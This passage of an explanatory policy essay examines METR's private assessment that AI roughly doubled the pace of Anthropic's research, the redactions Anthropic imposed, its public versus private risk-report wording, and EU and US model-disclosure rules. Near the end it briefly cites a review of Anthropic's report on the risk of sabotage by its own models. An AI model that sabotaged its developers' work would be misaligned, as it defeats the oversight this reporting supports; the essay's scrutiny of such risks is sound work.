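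Unreleased models matter here because a one-time jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year, jumps once by 9 points and then continues at 10 a year. After twelve months it has gained 19 points, the same as if the rate had risen to 19 a year. Only data from later models can distinguish a jump from a faster trend. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but that explanation is hard to maintain once the internal models are included. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

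The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

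METR's overall judgement of "about twice as fast" also rests on interviews and on evidence that the public can't see. The team was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. An unusually slow stretch before October 2025 would make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

### Where the speed-up came from

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This finding covers only one lab and one year, but it is evidence about whether chips or know-how drives AI progress, which outsiders could not tell from public figures. Compute kept growing, so it may still account for much of the underlying progress.

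METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other causes more important in late 2025. One researcher it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor. On a simple reading of the 80% figure, progress without AI's help would run at about 1.2 times the old rate.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this implies for researchers. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Her starting point is that a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms and architectures. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

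total growth = growth from compute + growth from efficiency

If the total doubles and the compute part stays the same, the efficiency part has to more than double. If the two parts were equal, efficiency must triple, and if compute contributed half as much as efficiency, efficiency must grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

Finding those gains takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights the two equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. With compute unchanged, making discoveries two to three times as fast would require four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times as much because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

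Anthropic staff, voting with emoji in informal Slack polls, estimated their speed-up at about twelve times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain, so the agreement between the two numbers gives little support to either.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld items include intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

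Anthropic told METR that the cuts were meant to keep confidential details from helping rival developers speed up. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same ground. This competitive argument for secrecy is plausible for the bottlenecks, since a rival could use a list of what holds Anthropic back to decide where to focus its effort.

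| METR's finding | What readers get | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise 1.9 times as fast | The interval, the alternative results and a graph that includes internal models | The internal models' test results |
| Compute growth is not the cause | METR's conclusion | Anthropic's compute figures |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | A subjective estimate | METR's main reasons |
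| No clear bottleneck will stop further acceleration | METR's conclusion | The analysis of bottlenecks |

Readers can fit new lines to the graph's points and test public models independently. These checks cover the weakest part of METR's case for the present pace, because the benchmarks are increasingly saturated and the more informative evidence is missing. METR noted that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

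When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, it similarly gave outside reviewers details about the model's jump in capability that it did not publish. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation, which attributes the jump to human research and not to AI assistance. Anthropic called this the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". The public cannot tell whether the advance was a new architecture, a training method or something else.

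METR also disclosed that, midway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the company's own snapshot of how it allocates compute, but METR did not verify the split. According to METR, one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

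### The August risk report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but less than twofold, according to Brinsa. The private version was less definite. Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

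METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It judged that the public wording understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The numerical difference is tiny, but Anthropic's safety policy required the company to act at an acceleration of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

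Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause. Observed or expected progress can meet it. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had crossed it, but METR's measure differs slightly from the policy's. METR's baseline is the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slow, and its estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to capabilities overall. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its share sale that the threshold had been met, based on what it expected from future models.

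METR (2026) had already found problems with Anthropic's February risk report. In May 2026, METR judged the report's evidence inadequate to support its conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

### What the EU asks about architecture

METR depends on a company's consent, whereas a regulator can demand answers. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its Model Documentation Form asks for:

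- a general description of the architecture, in a recommended 20 words or so
- the main design choices and the reasons for them, in about 100 words
- the total number of parameters, to at least two significant figures
- the training compute, the training time and the amount of training data

A reasonable answer to the first item would be "a mixture-of-experts transformer that alternates full and windowed attention." The numbers are more revealing, because anyone who knows the training compute and the number of tokens can calculate the active parameter count.

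The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives the documentation only if it asks. National authorities request it through the Office. Companies that build products on a model also get the description of its architecture and at least a size band. The highest band is "more than one trillion parameters", and all three outside estimates for GPT-5.5, from 1.5 to 9.7 trillion, fall into that band.

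The code encourages developers to consider publishing their answers but doesn't require them to. They must, however, publish a summary of their training data, in which the highest band for text is more than 10 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, with 14.8 trillion, and V4-Pro, with 33 trillion, would both fall in that band.

The duties are heavier above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, where the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Under the code, it also gives the AI Office a report with a high-level description of the architecture, and keeps a detailed description in case the office asks for it. The public gets at most a summary of the report, and only if publishing one helps to assess or reduce the risk.

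The AI Office could therefore request the detailed description of GPT-6 Astra, which should show whether any layers run more than once. But the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, so the Office could not simply announce the answer.

### DeepSeek-V4 and the open-source exemption

The Act exempts developers from giving this documentation to the authorities or other companies if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

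DeepSeek's public model card and technical report for V4 meet the condition on architecture, with far more detail than the EU's form requests. If V4's licence also qualifies, publication replaces a private file. But this rule probably isn't why DeepSeek published, since it had described V3 just as fully in December 2024, eight months before the EU duties began.

Whether V4-Pro is exempt depends on its training compute. The rule 6 × active parameters × tokens gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 3% below the threshold. The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention and all of the later training. For V3, DeepSeek's engineers gave a total about 12% higher than the rule does. The same increase would put V4-Pro at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and end the exemption, but the proportion may not carry over because V4-Pro's attention works differently. Outsiders can make this calculation only because DeepSeek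 published the inputs.

### What American rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about ten times V4-Pro's compute. They must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model that includes its release date, languages, types of output and intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require developers to describe a model's architecture or size.

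The large developers also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Like METR's assessment, these summaries cover models that nobody outside the company can use. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they have to explain the nature of the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it doesn't cover architecture either.

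At the federal level, the companies' commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. An audit of those controls might not cover architecture at all, since an auditor can check who approves a risky training run without knowing how many layers the model has.

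| Measure | Architecture and size | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| EU, most general-purpose models | short description, parameter count | AI Office on request; a shorter version for companies that build on the model |
| EU, models with systemic risk | detailed description as well | AI Office on request |
| California SB 53 | not required | – |
| New York RAISE Act | not required | – |
| White House Accord | standards for internal controls still to come | – |

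### Private access or public knowledge

METR's findings from private access are the strongest evidence in its favor. The internal models raised the estimate and made a lasting change of pace more plausible, and nobody could have found the mismatch in the August report by reading the public version. Anthropic was very unlikely to publish its bottlenecks and forecasts, so the alternative to a redacted assessment was probably no assessment.

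Private access can also help keep redactions from misleading readers. Anthropic gave METR both the full and redacted drafts of a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer with both drafts can warn readers if the cuts change the meaning, even when it can't reveal what was cut.

This kind of disclosure is weak because the company can stop it at any time. Anthropic dropped the compute check without having to defend the decision to anyone with power over it, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access later for criticising redactions. METR doesn't depend on just one company. For an earlier report, it tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. Still, all four could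 refuse next time. Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators from several organisations would reduce the reliance on METR's judgement, but the evaluators would still need Anthropic's permission.

Anyone can check public information without being chosen to do so. Bojie Li released the code and questions behind his first estimate of GPT-5.5's size, so two outside researchers quickly found its scoring error. If METR made a comparable mistake in its 80% estimate, only METR, Anthropic and anyone they chose to consult could find it. Private review can work, as when METR caught the miscounted survey answer in February's report, but it depends on a few people having enough time.

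Publication can't replace inspection, however. DeepSeek's papers are public, but readers still have to trust the company's token counts, and they would have to trust a closed lab's published compute figure too. An evaluator with access to internal records could check such a figure, and the public could then use it. Combining publication with inspection would suit numbers such as total training compute or the length of a model's hidden reasoning, which reveal much less than a description of the method. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly proposes that Anthropic explain the reasoning behind its productivity claims, even if it has to redact some of the evidence, and preferably let a third party interview the staff.

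Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company and read the full assessment. Legislators could then act on evidence that voters can't see. This would help oversight, but independent researchers still wouldn't have the evidence. Time limits on redactions would help them more. If a technical lead loses half its value in six to twelve months, as PitchBook estimates, most of what Anthropic removed in November 2026 should be much less sensitive by the end of 2027. Publishing it then would let outsiders check METR's estimate, though too late to influence decisions about the models it describes.
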